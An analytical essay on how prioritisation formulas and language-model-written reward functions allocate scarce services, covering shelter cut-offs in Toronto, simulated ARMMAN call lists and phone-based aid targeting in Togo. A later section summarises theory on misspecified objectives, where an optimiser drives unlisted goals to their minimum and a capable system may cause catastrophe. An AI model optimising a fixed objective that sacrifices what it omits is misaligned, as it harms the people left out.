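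The size of the bonus has to be set for a particular capacity, however. When Gale and Marian calculated the bonuses for selecting 5% of pupils and then selected a different percentage, the correction got worse. Capacity can also change faster than anyone revises a formula. The City of Toronto's *2024 Street Needs Assessment Key Highlights* (2025) reports that delays to a housing benefit halted movement into and out of the city's shelters in April 2024. The benefit resumed in October, and from November to May about 480 people a month moved into permanent housing. A bonus that has a mild effect with 480 places a month could shut out people who don't receive it in a month with far fewer places.

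### Ranked categories and fixed shares

Many agencies sort people into categories instead of giving each person a score. Moon and Guha compare two ways of dividing places between such categories. In hierarchical prioritisation, the agency ranks the categories and serves them in order. In weighted prioritisation, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

Under the hierarchical design, only people in the cut-off category, where the places run out, have a chance between 0 and 1. For each of them it is

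(K − number of people in higher categories) / number of people in this category

Suppose 50 places are left for the 200 people in the cut-off category, so each has a 25% chance. If ten more people join a higher category, only 40 places are left, and the chance falls to 20%. Growth in the lower categories doesn't affect people in the higher ones, so rising demand reduces only the chances of those at the bottom.

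In the weighted design, a person's chance is

(category's weight / sum of all weights) × K / number of people in the category

with a maximum of 1. These weights are shares of the places, so they work differently from a weight ratio in an optimiser. If the two groups of 500 had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they would get 70 and 30 of 100 places, or 280 and 120 of 400, however close their scores were. An optimiser's weights guarantee no such share. Ranking people one by one is a special case of the hierarchical design, with one person in each category, and a bonus only changes their order.

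The weighted design's fixed shares rule out complete exclusion, but they don't ensure that a preference is slight. The formula divides each category's weight by its size, so a weight of 0.3 is generous to a group that makes up a tenth of applicants. If the remaining nine tenths had a weight of 0.7, each member of the small group would have nearly four times the chance of anyone else.

Moon and Guha assume that places left over in one category go unused. If a category of four people is entitled to eight places, four stay empty. Because of this assumption and the fixed weights, growth in one category never affects another in their weighted design. The assumption also means that some people get nothing even when there are enough places for everyone. Most agencies would give the spare places to people in other categories, and Moon and Guha acknowledge that this could reduce the disparities. The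 assumption has no effect when places are very scarce, because every category then has enough people to fill its share.

### How large is the gap?

Moon and Guha compare groups that are spread across several categories, such as refugee claimants and everyone else, by calculating the proportion of each group that can expect to be served. They measure the gap both as the difference between the two proportions and as a log-ratio, the natural logarithm of their ratio. A group with twice the other's chance has a log-ratio of 0.69, and a group with half the chance has one of −0.69.

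The absolute difference and the log-ratio can behave very differently when capacity changes. In one of the paper's examples, 40% of one group and 1% of another get the service. The absolute difference is 39 percentage points, and the log-ratio is 3.69, meaning the first group's chance is 40 times as high. If a small budget increase adds one percentage point to each group's chance, the absolute difference stays at 39 points, but the first group's chance is now about 20 times as high.

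Moon and Guha apply these measures to an example that uses Toronto data, in which 468 homes go to people in shelters. The hierarchical design ranks families above single adults, and refugee claimants are more likely than others to be in families. Under this design, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get a home. The difference is only 1.1 percentage points, but a refugee claimant's chance is 26% higher. With weights of 0.7 for families and 0.3 for single adults, which Moon and Guha chose arbitrarily, the relative gap falls to 13%.

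They suggest that the relative gap may better reflect how people in the queue experience the system, while the absolute difference may reassure policymakers. They didn't ask people in shelters about this. The size of the relative gap also depends on which outcome is counted. The chance of getting no home is 94.5% for refugee claimants and 95.6% for others, a relative gap of about 1%. Both descriptions are accurate, and an agency would need to publish the underlying proportions for readers to judge.

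The hierarchy also has a larger effect in this example than the refugee comparison suggests. The City of Toronto's *2024 Street Needs Assessment* (2025) counted 1,596 families in city accommodation, far more than 468 homes could serve. Under the hierarchy, every home would therefore go to a family and single adults would get none, whereas the fixed shares would give single adults about 140 homes.

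Moon and Guha model a single round of 468 homes, which is close to the number of people Toronto housed in an average month that winter and spring. Over many months, single adults might be housed after the families had left. But another 767 families were waiting for a shelter place in October 2024, so the higher category could keep refilling.

The main theoretical claim is that relative disparities under the hierarchical design "can become arbitrarily large as resources become scarce". The derivation in Moon and Guha's appendix supports a narrower claim. Once places are so scarce that only the top category gets any, the ratio between two groups' chances is

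proportion of group 1 in the top category / proportion of group 2 in the top category

This expression does not include the number of places, so in the Toronto example the relative gap would stay at 26% whether the city had 468 homes or ten. The ratio can grow without limit only if one of the groups has almost no members in the top category.

A bonus can create this situation when a program ranks people one by one. In the example of the two groups of 500, scores run from 0 to 1 and the bonus is 0.05. With 400 places, a member of the named group has a 13% higher chance than someone in the other group. With 100 places the chance is 67% higher, with 50 it is three times as high, and with 30 it is eleven times as high. With 25 places, the other group has no chance. The absolute difference is five percentage points in every case, because the named group always gets 25 more places. An agency that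 tracked only this difference would see no change as budget cuts brought the other group closer to exclusion.

### The case for ranking by need

This doesn't make cut-offs wrong in themselves, since the alternatives also leave people out. Suppose ten of 100 people each have a 90% risk of serious harm without help, and the other 90 each have a 10% risk. The service has ten places and always prevents the harm to those it helps. If the agency ranks people by risk, it can expect to prevent nine cases. If it draws names at random, it can expect to prevent 1.8. A queue would do no better than a random draw unless the people at greatest risk happened to apply early, and people who are hard to reach often apply late.

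Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024) observe in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance* that rental assistance programmes typically pay out on a first-come, first-served basis, without systematically considering who is likely to become homeless. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they used administrative records to rank people facing eviction by that risk. Their system identified people in need of support at least 20% better than simpler ways of prioritising, and they report that it was fair across race and gender. Moon and Guha likewise accept that a lottery or a queue may be ethically or politically unacceptable when some people's needs are much more acute.

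The philosophical argument about lotteries also depends on how much people's needs differ. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) draws on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have a claim to a good even if someone else's claim is stronger. Broome argues that if two people with equal claims should have equal chances, it is implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance. The paper gives the example of two patients who need the same kidney and whose chances of survival are 51% and 49%. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that a lottery can itself be very unfair when claims differ greatly. If the patients' chances were 99% and 1%, a lottery weighted by those chances would still occasionally give the kidney to the second patient.

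This argument applies to the bonus of 0.05, because the bonus excludes the most people when their scores are closest together. An official who asks for a slight preference hasn't asked for one group to get every place. The average score fell by less than 1%, which is a reasonable defence of using group membership to break ties, but not of excluding everyone else. A lottery in which each person's chance was proportional to their score, including the bonus, would split the 100 places about 52 to 48.

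Jain and colleagues propose that agencies combine ranking with a lottery, giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and holding a weighted lottery among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They assumed there were places for a quarter of the people and aimed to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Half the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, and a lottery among people on either side of the cut-off decided the rest. Compared with strict ranking, the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed that long fell by only 0.8%.

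## Does the emphasis stay proportionate once it is optimised, and who pays for it?

The arithmetic of cut-offs shows that a small bonus can shut people out, but not how large a bonus a language model will choose. Two simulation studies modelled on ARMMAN's phone calls covered every step from the written instruction to the list of calls. In Xiong and Tambe's study, a slight preference more than tripled the named group's share of the calls. In *Balancing Act*, a preference for one group reduced the benefit to another group that the instruction didn't mention.

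### A bonus for each call

In VORTEX, Xiong and Tambe's system, the bonus that the language model adds to the existing reward function is a "shaping reward", which depends on a mother's features. The simulation had 800 mothers in eight types of 100 each, one for every combination of high or low income, high or low education, and older or younger age. The planner could make up to 400 calls a round for 50 weeks. The base reward was 0.8 for an engaged mother and 0.2 for one who was not engaged. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the bonuses, and the planner maximised

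total reward = base reward of all mothers + bonuses of the mothers called

A weight ratio makes a good outcome for the named group count for more, so a member whom a call would not help gets no extra priority. VORTEX's bonus moves her up the list anyway, because the planner receives it for the call itself. However, a planner that maximises the sum of base reward and bonuses never gives up more base reward than it gains in bonuses, so small bonuses can't make the overall results much worse.

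After each simulated round, the system compares the overall reward and the named group's share of calls with the previous round's. It adds a written comparison, with advice on which bonuses to change, to Gemini's next prompt. In theory, this loop should slow down by itself. Xiong and Tambe derive a correct bonus that depends on how far the group's share is from the desired share and shrinks as the share rises, but the word "slightly" doesn't specify a desired share.

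In the prompt printed in the paper, the researchers asked Gemini to raise the group's share above its starting level "towards a 50% target" and suggested bonuses between −0.02 and +0.02. They therefore chose part of the preference's strength themselves. The target suits a group that starts below half, but it contradicts the request to favour high-income mothers, who already received 78% of the calls.

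A printed log for older mothers shows a fault in the feedback. Their share rose from 47.6% to 53.3% in the first round. The feedback message included both a statement that the share had reached the 50% target and advice to increase the bonus to reach 50%. The same advice followed the second round, when the share was 54.0%. The advice did no harm between those two rounds because Gemini left its values at +0.02 for older mothers and −0.01 for younger ones. The second value is a penalty, which the prompt allowed for everyone outside the named group, although someone who asks to favour older mothers has not necessarily asked to penalise younger ones.

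### From 88 calls to 300

The main experiment tested six preferences, each a request to "slightly prefer" mothers with a certain feature. The paper gives the clearest figures for low income. Under the base reward, low-income mothers received 22% of the calls. With the preference, they received 75%. If the planner used all 400 calls, these shares mean:

| Group | Calls per round, base reward | Calls per round, slight preference |
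|---|---|---|
| 400 low-income mothers | 88 | 300 |
| 400 high-income mothers | 312 | 100 |

Xiong and Tambe describe the base policy as clearly biased and the preference as an effective correction. There is a case for this reading, since half of the mothers were getting little more than a fifth of the calls, and an official who wanted to change that might welcome a large shift.

But an equal split would have given each group 200 calls, and low-income mothers got 100 more than that. High-income mothers started with 3.5 times as many calls as low-income mothers and ended with a third as many, so the new imbalance was almost as large as the old one. The study does not test whether 75% is "slight". It does not define the word, report a health worker's judgement, or compare the instruction with one that uses "strongly" or no degree word.

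The bias that the preference corrected also came from the simulation. Xiong and Tambe set the mothers' probabilities of listening by hand. In both income groups, a call to a mother who is not engaged raises her chance of being engaged the following week by an average of 52.5 percentage points. But the effect lasts longer for high-income mothers, because without further calls they are more likely to stay engaged and less likely to re-engage on their own. A planner that accounts for later weeks therefore gives them priority. ARMMAN's actual call list in 2022 favoured lower-income households without any added preference.

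### How much bonus 75% requires

The paper doesn't report the bonuses behind the 75% figure, but it publishes all the probabilities, so a rough reconstruction is possible. Under the base reward, ranking the mothers by Whittle index without discounting later weeks gives low-income mothers 22% of the calls. The overall reward is about 433 per round, close to the paper's median of about 432. The table below shows the results of adding bonuses to the same calculation. The first column is the difference between the bonus for low-income mothers and the bonus or penalty for high-income mothers.

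| Difference in bonus | Calls to low-income mothers | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 22% |
| 0.04 | 144 | 36% |
| 0.07 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.09 | 212 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 300 | 75% |

Raising the bonus from 0.09 to 0.10, as in the last two rows, reassigns 88 calls. With only eight types of mother, a whole type can overtake another at once, so a real population would probably respond more smoothly. Still, the bonuses alone give little reason to regard 0.09 as moderate and 0.10 as drastic.

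The printed guideline allows a difference of at most 0.04, from a bonus of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.02. In the reconstruction, this gives low-income mothers 36% of the calls, which many officials might accept as a slight correction. The 75% result requires more than twice that difference, so Gemini may have exceeded the guideline or worked from a different prompt. The reconstruction also puts the starting share of older mothers at 39%, while the printed log puts it at 47.6%, though the log may come from a different set-up.

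It also suggests that such a large shift would barely show in the overall reward. The move from 22% to 75% lowers the total by about 3%, because the planner replaces high-income mothers with low-income mothers who benefit nearly as much. Xiong and Tambe report that every preference they tested reduced the overall reward.

### What the convergence proof guarantees

Xiong and Tambe prove that VORTEX's repeated adjustments settle on a Pareto-optimal result, which means that no other plan does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The two goals are the overall reward and closeness to the desired distribution of calls. A planner can combine them in one formula:

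λ × overall reward − (1 − λ) × distance from the desired distribution

As λ rises from near 0 to near 1, the planner shifts from optimising almost only the preference to optimising almost only the overall reward. Each value in between can lead to a different plan, and the set of all Pareto-optimal plans is called the Pareto frontier.

The proof assumes that the language model's reading of the instruction corresponds to "some implicit scalarization weight λ". It also assumes that the planner always finds the best plan, that the distance from the desired distribution is a convex function, and that the written feedback points in the right direction on average. Xiong and Tambe call the last assumption the most critical, but the advice to keep raising a bonus that had already met its target is a reason to doubt it.

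Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof doesn't determine which λ the model will use. Plans that give the named group 30% and 75% of calls can both lie on the frontier. In one figure, two runs of VORTEX start from the same point and end with different plans, one with a higher overall reward and one that satisfies the preference more fully. Xiong and Tambe present this as a strength, since officials can give feedback and rerun the system until they like the balance. They also see a benefit in officials not having to specify a trade-off weight. But if officials don't specify it, the strength of the preference depends on the model and on whoever wrote the rest of its prompt.

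The comparison with the Decision-Language Model supports the narrower claim that keeping the base reward protects overall results. Over five rounds with a preference for low-income mothers, VORTEX's overall reward dropped at first, then stayed high and stable. The Decision-Language Model's overall reward and low-income share both fluctuated, and the share peaked when the reward fell dramatically. This older model writes a complete reward function each time, so nothing ties a new function to the goal of keeping all mothers engaged.

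VORTEX's low-income share, by contrast, rose steadily over the five rounds, and Xiong and Tambe count this as a success. But when the intended preference is slight, a share that keeps rising could equally be a sign that the system has no way to limit the increase.

### Losses for groups nobody mentioned

High-income mothers as a whole lost 212 calls a round in VORTEX's simulation, but the loss need not have been equal among them. The reconstruction gives this breakdown, with 200 mothers in each row:

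| Mothers | Calls, base reward | Calls, bonus difference of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high education | 90 | 200 |
| Low income, low education | 0 | 100 |
| High income, high education | 143 | 88 |
| High income, low education | 167 | 12 |

Mothers with little education and a high income lose nearly all their calls. The remaining calls to high-income mothers go mostly to the better educated, who respond more strongly under the assumed probabilities. The share of all calls going to mothers with little education therefore falls from 42% to 28%. An official who wanted to help disadvantaged women could easily miss this, because the instruction concerned only income.

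*Balancing Act* studies such changes, which it calls unintended utility shifts. A mother's utility is the number of weeks she is engaged. In one example, the team instructed the Decision-Language Model, "Prioritize agents with low income". Total benefit rose for low-income mothers and fell for highly educated mothers.

The team attributes such shifts to correlations between features. Suppose that 10% of low-income mothers are graduates, compared with 40% of other mothers, and that a programme divides 100 calls equally between the two income groups, choosing mothers at random within each. Graduates then get 25 calls. If a preference gives low-income mothers 75 of the calls, graduates get 17.5. This can happen even if the formula doesn't include education. Correlation isn't necessary, though. Every combination of features is equally common among VORTEX's simulated mothers, and differences in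 how much each type gains from a call are enough to cause the shifts.

A group can also lose benefit when an official asks for it to have priority. The team gave the Decision-Language Model instructions that prioritised two groups, such as older mothers and mothers with low education. Across 12 such instructions and 15 simulated populations with real ARMMAN features, whichever of the two groups did worse received on average 5.3% less benefit than under equal rewards.

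The results also depend on how broadly "low income" is defined. The main results count only the lowest or highest category of a feature, such as the lowest of seven income brackets. When the team counted the three lowest or highest categories instead, the combined change for the two named groups was negative for every system tested, including the team's own. The Decision-Language Model's 6.2% gain became an 8.7% loss. The gains had gone to people in the most extreme category, and people in neighbouring categories, whom many officials would also call poor, may have been left worse off.

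### A separate adjudicator

*Balancing Act* proposes the Social Choice Language Model, which separates writing reward functions from choosing among them. Gemini Pro writes 20 candidate functions over five rounds, much as in the Decision-Language Model. An adjudicator, a component outside the language model, then picks one using a rule the user has selected. The main tests simulated 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 calls a week.

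The adjudicator treats each request in the instruction as a voter and each reward function as a candidate. It first scores how well each function serves each request. The more accurate version simulates the calls and measures how much better each function serves a request than equal rewards would. In a version that needs less computation, a language model rates each function from 1 to 5.

The adjudicator then combines the scores with a social welfare function, a rule for turning several parties' interests into one decision. The user can choose from three. The utilitarian rule picks the function with the highest sum of scores, the Nash rule the one with the highest product, and the egalitarian rule the one whose lowest score is highest. For example, three functions might have these scores for older mothers and for low-income mothers:

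| Function | Older | Low income | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

The utilitarian rule selects A, the Nash rule selects B and the egalitarian rule selects C. Officials could disagree about which rule is best, but they would know which one the system had applied.

With instructions that named two groups, the utilitarian version produced a combined gain of 21.5% and a gain of 2.2% for the worse-off group. The egalitarian version produced a combined gain of 11.5% and a gain of 2.1% for the worse-off group. It was no better for that group on average, although the team reports that it divided the gains more evenly in individual cases. The results were weaker when the scores came from a language model instead of a simulation, and under all three rules the worse-off group benefited less than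 it did with equal rewards.

The instructions in these tests use "prioritize" or "focus on", never "slightly", and the example in the printed prompt for the ARMMAN data gives no reward to mothers outside the named group. The adjudicator favours the highest-scoring functions, so on its own it would tend to strengthen a preference. According to a footnote in the paper, users could give each request an importance weight. An official could then record that a preference matters only a little, but somebody would again have to turn "a little" into a number.

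### Asking in words and scoring the shift

Users can also ask the Social Choice Language Model not to change how benefit is distributed across other features. The adjudicator then scores each function by the earth mover's distance between the distribution of benefit under equal rewards and the distribution under that function. This distance depends on how much benefit has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and how far. If the levels of education are one unit apart, moving 10% of the benefit up one level gives a distance of 0.1, and moving it up two levels gives 0.2. A small distance means the preference has hardly changed how benefit is distributed across that feature.

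The team compared this with asking the Decision-Language Model to avoid side effects. The comparison used the same 15 simulated populations and 18 instructions, six naming one group and 12 naming two. The gain in the table is the change in benefit to the named group, or the sum of the changes for two groups.

| System and instruction | Gain for named groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, preference only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
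| Decision-Language Model, also asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, preference only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, shifts also scored | 15.4% | 0.099 |

The request in words eliminated the gain for the named groups and barely reduced the shift, from 0.302 to 0.276. With a standard error of 0.02 on each figure, that difference could be chance. Scoring the shift reduced it by more than two thirds, and the named groups still gained. The same pattern appeared in fully synthetic data, where the request in words left the shift almost unchanged and scoring reduced it from 1.218 to 0.239.

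The request in words failed even though the prompt, in the version *Balancing Act* prints, gave Gemini the distribution of benefit under equal rewards as a baseline, which the original Decision-Language Model had lacked. According to the prompt, the chosen function "shouldn't drastically change the distribution" for features the instruction didn't mention. "Drastically" is also a degree word, so the team was trying to control one vague instruction with another. Gemini also had to compare long lists of numbers by reading them, whereas a program could compare them exactly. The model was the first-generation Gemini Pro, and current models might do this better.

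The comparison somewhat favours the adjudicator, because it selected functions by the same distance that the team later used to grade them. This partly explains the size of the reduction, but not the finding that the named groups kept their gain, which the team assessed with a separate measure.

Preferences also reduced the total benefit to all mothers. The Decision-Language Model's reward functions lowered it by 6.2% compared with equal rewards, and asking the model in words to maximise the total reduced the loss only to 5.7%. When the adjudicator also scored the total, the loss was 3.9%. The losses must be larger as a share of the benefit from the calls themselves, because these totals include mothers who would have listened anyway.

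### Simulated effects of a call

Much of the data behind these results is artificial. *Balancing Act* used ARMMAN's records for the mothers' features and for their listening when they weren't called. It generated the effect of a call with a formula, because ARMMAN had made too few calls for reliable estimates. In all three versions of the formula, calls help older, poorer or better educated mothers more, but the weight of each feature differs.

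These assumptions largely determine who loses calls when one group is preferred. If calls actually helped less educated mothers more, those mothers might lose few calls to a preference for low-income mothers, or even gain some. In two of the versions, one feature has such a large weight that the formula would push many probabilities above 100%. The program presumably capped these probabilities, which would make many mothers look equally responsive and allow a small bonus to change their ranking more.

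The simulations can therefore show that a method detects and reduces a shift, but not how large the shift would be among real mothers, which mothers would lose out, or whether health workers would consider the resulting list a fair reading of their instruction. The distance also covers only the three features in the simulation (age, income and education), so a shift between language groups could have gone unnoticed.

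### Goals left off the list

A theoretical result helps explain why an optimiser sacrifices whatever its objective leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. If the machine keeps improving its objective until it settles on a final state, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, if an omitted item were above its minimum, the machine could still take resources from it to improve an included one, so the state would not be final.

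Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. If all four start at 5, their sum is 20. If the system pursues only the first two and the others fall to zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, but the sum falls to about 14.

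A second theorem gives conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off, whichever incomplete objective the machine has. The conditions are that moving too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable, and that at least one item left out of the objective can fall far enough to do serious damage.

Only part of this applies to phone calls. The number of calls is fixed, so calling one mother can mean not calling another. But no group can get fewer than zero calls, and mothers without calls still receive the automated messages, which limits the harm. The objective also includes every mother's engagement through ARMMAN's base reward, but it leaves out how the benefit is distributed, for example between levels of education. The first theorem gives a reason to expect that an optimiser won't protect that distribution. It doesn't imply that every unmentioned group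 will end up with nothing, and the shifts in the *Balancing Act* simulations were partial.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is for the machine to keep every unlisted item at its current level, so that any improvement in a suitably chosen objective is a real improvement. The adjudicator's score for unintended shifts is a weaker version, since it discourages changes without forbidding them and covers only recorded features. The second is for the person to revise the objective regularly, listing whatever matters most at the time, and for the machine to change things slowly enough for the person to react. A weekly call list gives officials a natural opportunity to do this, provided they can see who has lost calls since the last revision.

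Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that it remained unclear whether scenarios like those in the 2021 paper are easy to avoid. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this while still yielding valuable results. They are concerned with superintelligent systems, whereas a planner that can only reorder a phone list already has limited capability.

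*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) applies more directly to allocation. It proves that a formula for trading goals off against each other can lead to a disastrous outcome if and only if at least one point on the Pareto frontier is disastrous for the people concerned. Giving every call to a single group can be such a point, because no other plan would serve that group better. VORTEX's proof guarantees a result somewhere on the frontier, which rules out waste but not a plan that leaves everyone outside the named group without calls.

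## How can "vulnerable" or "hard to reach" come to mean something else?

The simulated preferences for low-income mothers were often too strong, but they did favour those mothers, because ARMMAN records income. A preference for "vulnerable" or "hard to reach" people favours whoever matches the proxy used for the phrase.

Even a small weight can fail to help the people it is meant for. The formula may use a feature that has little to do with being vulnerable or hard to reach, or a sensible feature that also separates people by ethnicity or sex. And no formula can favour people the agency has no record of, who may be the hardest to reach.

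### From "technical challenges" to youth and language

In one of their 16 instructions to Gemini, Behari and colleagues asked it to "infer technical challenges in reaching the phone" that might mark mothers as "at-risk", and to "give slight preference" to them. The team meant mothers who get the messages on a phone they do not own, so their reference function favoured those who use a husband's or family phone.

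In the run printed in the paper's appendix, Gemini wrote two functions and compared their simulated results. One gave 2.1 to engaged mothers aged 31 to 50 who use a husband's or family phone, and 0.1 to all other engaged mothers. It had the right phone features but limited them to one age range. Gemini rejected it and selected this one:

reward = engaged × (1 + 5 × aged 10–20 + 4 × aged 21–30 + 3 × speaks Gujarati + 2 × uses a family phone)

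A husband's phone earns nothing extra. The function values mothers as follows:

| Engaged mother | Reward |
|---|---|
| Aged 35, speaks Marathi, husband's phone | 1 |
| Aged 35, speaks Marathi, family phone | 3 |
| Aged 25, speaks Marathi, own phone | 5 |
| Aged 25, speaks Gujarati, own phone | 8 |
| Aged 18, speaks Gujarati, family phone | 11 |

A 25-year-old with her own phone counts five times as much as a 35-year-old who depends on her husband's, the reverse of what the team intended. The appendix does not include Gemini's reasons. One can only guess that young mothers have less control over a household's phone, or that Gujarati speakers struggle with messages in other languages, yet the function gives these guesses more weight than phone ownership, which ARMMAN records.

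The simulated results gave Gemini little reason to reject the function. Mothers without their own phone supplied 66.2% of all engagement under the selected function and 65.3% under the other function, so Gemini picked the better one by that measure. About 90% of the engagement came from mothers aged 30 or under. Because these mothers all received a large age bonus, it did little to change their order relative to one another.

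Gujarati speakers accounted for 0.00% of the engagement under both functions, presumably because the sample of 48 mothers included none. If so, the bonus for speaking Gujarati could not have affected any simulated call. In a region with many Gujarati speakers, the bonus could reorder the whole list, and the test would not have revealed this.

### Why the score looked good

Behari and colleagues checked Gemini's choice of features by precision, the fraction of its features that are also in the reference function, and recall, the fraction of the reference features that it includes. The selected function uses four features, but only the family phone is among the two in the reference, so its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 0.5. Average precision for this instruction was even lower, at 0.04 without reflection and 0.06 with it. Yet the instruction's overall score was 0.92, on the scale where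 random calling scores 0 and the reference planner scores 1.

Part of the explanation is that the equal-for-all reward, which ignores the instruction completely, already scored 0.64. Gemini's functions covered about three quarters of the remaining distance:

(0.92 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.78

That is a real improvement, although the score of 0.64 is itself uncertain by about 0.1. It is less impressive than 0.92 suggests.

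The score is also a sum of outcomes across the whole target group, so it does not depend on which members benefit. Suppose two planners each give eight of ten calls to mothers without their own phone. One chooses these mothers regardless of language, and the other chooses only those who speak Gujarati. If every call is equally effective, both planners get the same score.

Precision can also make a function look worse than it is. The feature list includes one for mothers who own their phone, and a function that favours everyone *without* that feature would select the same mothers as the reference function, yet its precision and recall would both be 0. For the same instruction, Gemini also wrote a function that favours mothers who use a husband's phone and who enrolled through an NGO, ARMMAN or a health centre. All the engagement in the printed simulations came from mothers enrolled in one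 of these three ways, so the enrolment condition probably excludes nobody, but it still lowers the function's precision to 0.25. This function overlooks family phones, but it is much closer to what the team meant than the one that favours youth and Gujarati. An average precision of 0.06 is therefore a reason to check who gets the calls, but it doesn't prove that the calls went to the wrong mothers.

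Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini found correlated substitutes for the intended features. This could be true, but they do not measure the correlations. A substitute that works for one group of mothers may also fail for another, which matters because the team designed the system partly for programmes that expand into new regions.

Their other reply is that ambiguous instructions may need human input and that experts should monitor the results. This is reasonable, since nobody could know from "technical challenges" alone that the team meant phone ownership. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. Another instruction, which had the same reference function, was a plain request for a slight preference for women "who do not own their own phone". Its average precision was still only 0.11 after reflection. For the instruction about mothers who speak Hindi, precision was 0.87 and recall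 was 1.00.

The wording of the feature list may explain the contrast. The list has a feature named "Speaks Hindi", but expressing that someone doesn't own a phone requires combining "Phone owner 1 (e.g., husband)" with "Phone owner 2 (e.g., family)", or reversing the feature for ownership. Experts would also have to review the function itself. The percentages that Behari and colleagues want them to monitor showed nothing unusual about Gujarati speakers, but anyone who read the function would have seen the bonus.

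### Accurate features that carry a second trait

Behari and colleagues note that language is an important indicator of ethnicity in the Indian subcontinent. In the "technical challenges" function, language was probably the wrong feature. If an official wanted to favour mothers who cannot follow messages in the region's main language, it would be the right feature, but a bonus for it would still move calls from one ethnic group to another. Correcting how the request was turned into a function wouldn't remove this effect, because the function would already match the request.

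Phone ownership is linked to sex in the same way. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from 2018 and 2019 in which 33% of women and 71% of men in rural Togo owned a phone. If women and men are equal in number, about 70% of the people without a phone are women, so a preference for people without phones would largely be a preference for women. Many officials would welcome that, but they should know about it before they choose the weight.

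The best-known example is an American health care algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs, as a stand-in for how ill they were. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed, even though it didn't use race as a feature.

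Removing a sensitive trait from a formula is therefore not enough, and an agency has to check the results by group. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues compared each group's share of the people selected with its share of the poor. None of the methods they tested treated groups equally on every trait, and selecting whole regions produced the largest differences. Under selection by phone records, women were no more likely than men to be wrongly excluded, and differences between ethnic groups were small. But this audit covered only heads of household with an active phone number, so it could not detect harm to people without one.

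### Three meanings of "vulnerable" in Togo

Novissi, the Togolese programme behind this study, paid people cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. A minister said it was for "the most vulnerable population" and those most affected by the lockdown. When it started in April 2020, the government had no register of incomes, but it had a voter register that listed occupations. So in the capital region, "vulnerable" came to mean having an informal job.

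For a later phase in the countryside, the government and the charity GiveDirectly chose the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units. Within them, a computer program estimated each phone subscriber's poverty from records of calls, texts and other phone use, and those it rated poorest qualified. "Vulnerable" now meant having phone habits that the program associated with poverty. In their fairness audit, the researchers counted as vulnerable any head of household who was female, over 60, disabled, single or had more than five children. That definition doesn't consider wealth, so it includes a prosperous single woman and can leave out a destitute married father of four.

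The definitions select different people, and a rule chosen for one kind of vulnerability can be worse than chance at finding another. The rule about informal jobs was originally meant to help people whom the lockdown had put out of work. In the rural phase, it would have reached only 22% of the poorest people, compared with 30% for a random draw. This result doesn't mean that the rule failed in the capital.

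Phone records also predict vulnerability better under some definitions than others. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) trained models on phone records from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. They then measured the correlation between the models' predictions and survey answers, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none.

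| What the model tried to predict | Correlation, lowest to highest country |
|---|---|
| Household assets | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Consumption | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Mental health | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 to 0.03 |

Even the best result for food security, 0.17, accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people. An agency that wanted to favour the hungry would get an almost useless ranking from these records, but if it defined vulnerability as having few possessions, the ranking would be fairly good. The agency could easily keep the definition that the model can predict and still call the people it selects "vulnerable".

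Antonio Cordella of the London School of Economics (LSE) and Francesco Gualdi studied a similar process in Peru, where a national system classifies households as poor or not. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* reports their argument that such systems can change how a government defines a social problem and whom it considers deserving. They conclude that the classifications must stay open to challenge and revision, not that governments should avoid the technology.

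A stand-in can also lose accuracy over time. When Aiken and colleagues tested the Togolese method with a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, the fraction of selected people who were actually poor fell by 10 to 14%, a loss nearly as large as the method's advantage over selecting by region.

### People with no record

Every mother on ARMMAN's list has access to a phone, because the service consists of phone messages. An instruction to favour those who are hard to reach can therefore only change the ranking of mothers already enrolled. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of research on measuring poverty, warns that digital targeting may miss the most marginalised people where phone ownership is limited.

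Togo offers the most detailed account of how people drop out before a formula can rank them. Phone-based selection missed 53% of the poorest subscribers in the rural phase, compared with 59 to 78% for other methods available to the government. This was a clear improvement, but the figures cover only people with phones. Aiken and colleagues also estimated how many people met each of the programme's requirements:

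| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Being registered to vote | 83–98% of adults |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Having used the SIM card in recent months | 72–97% of those who registered |
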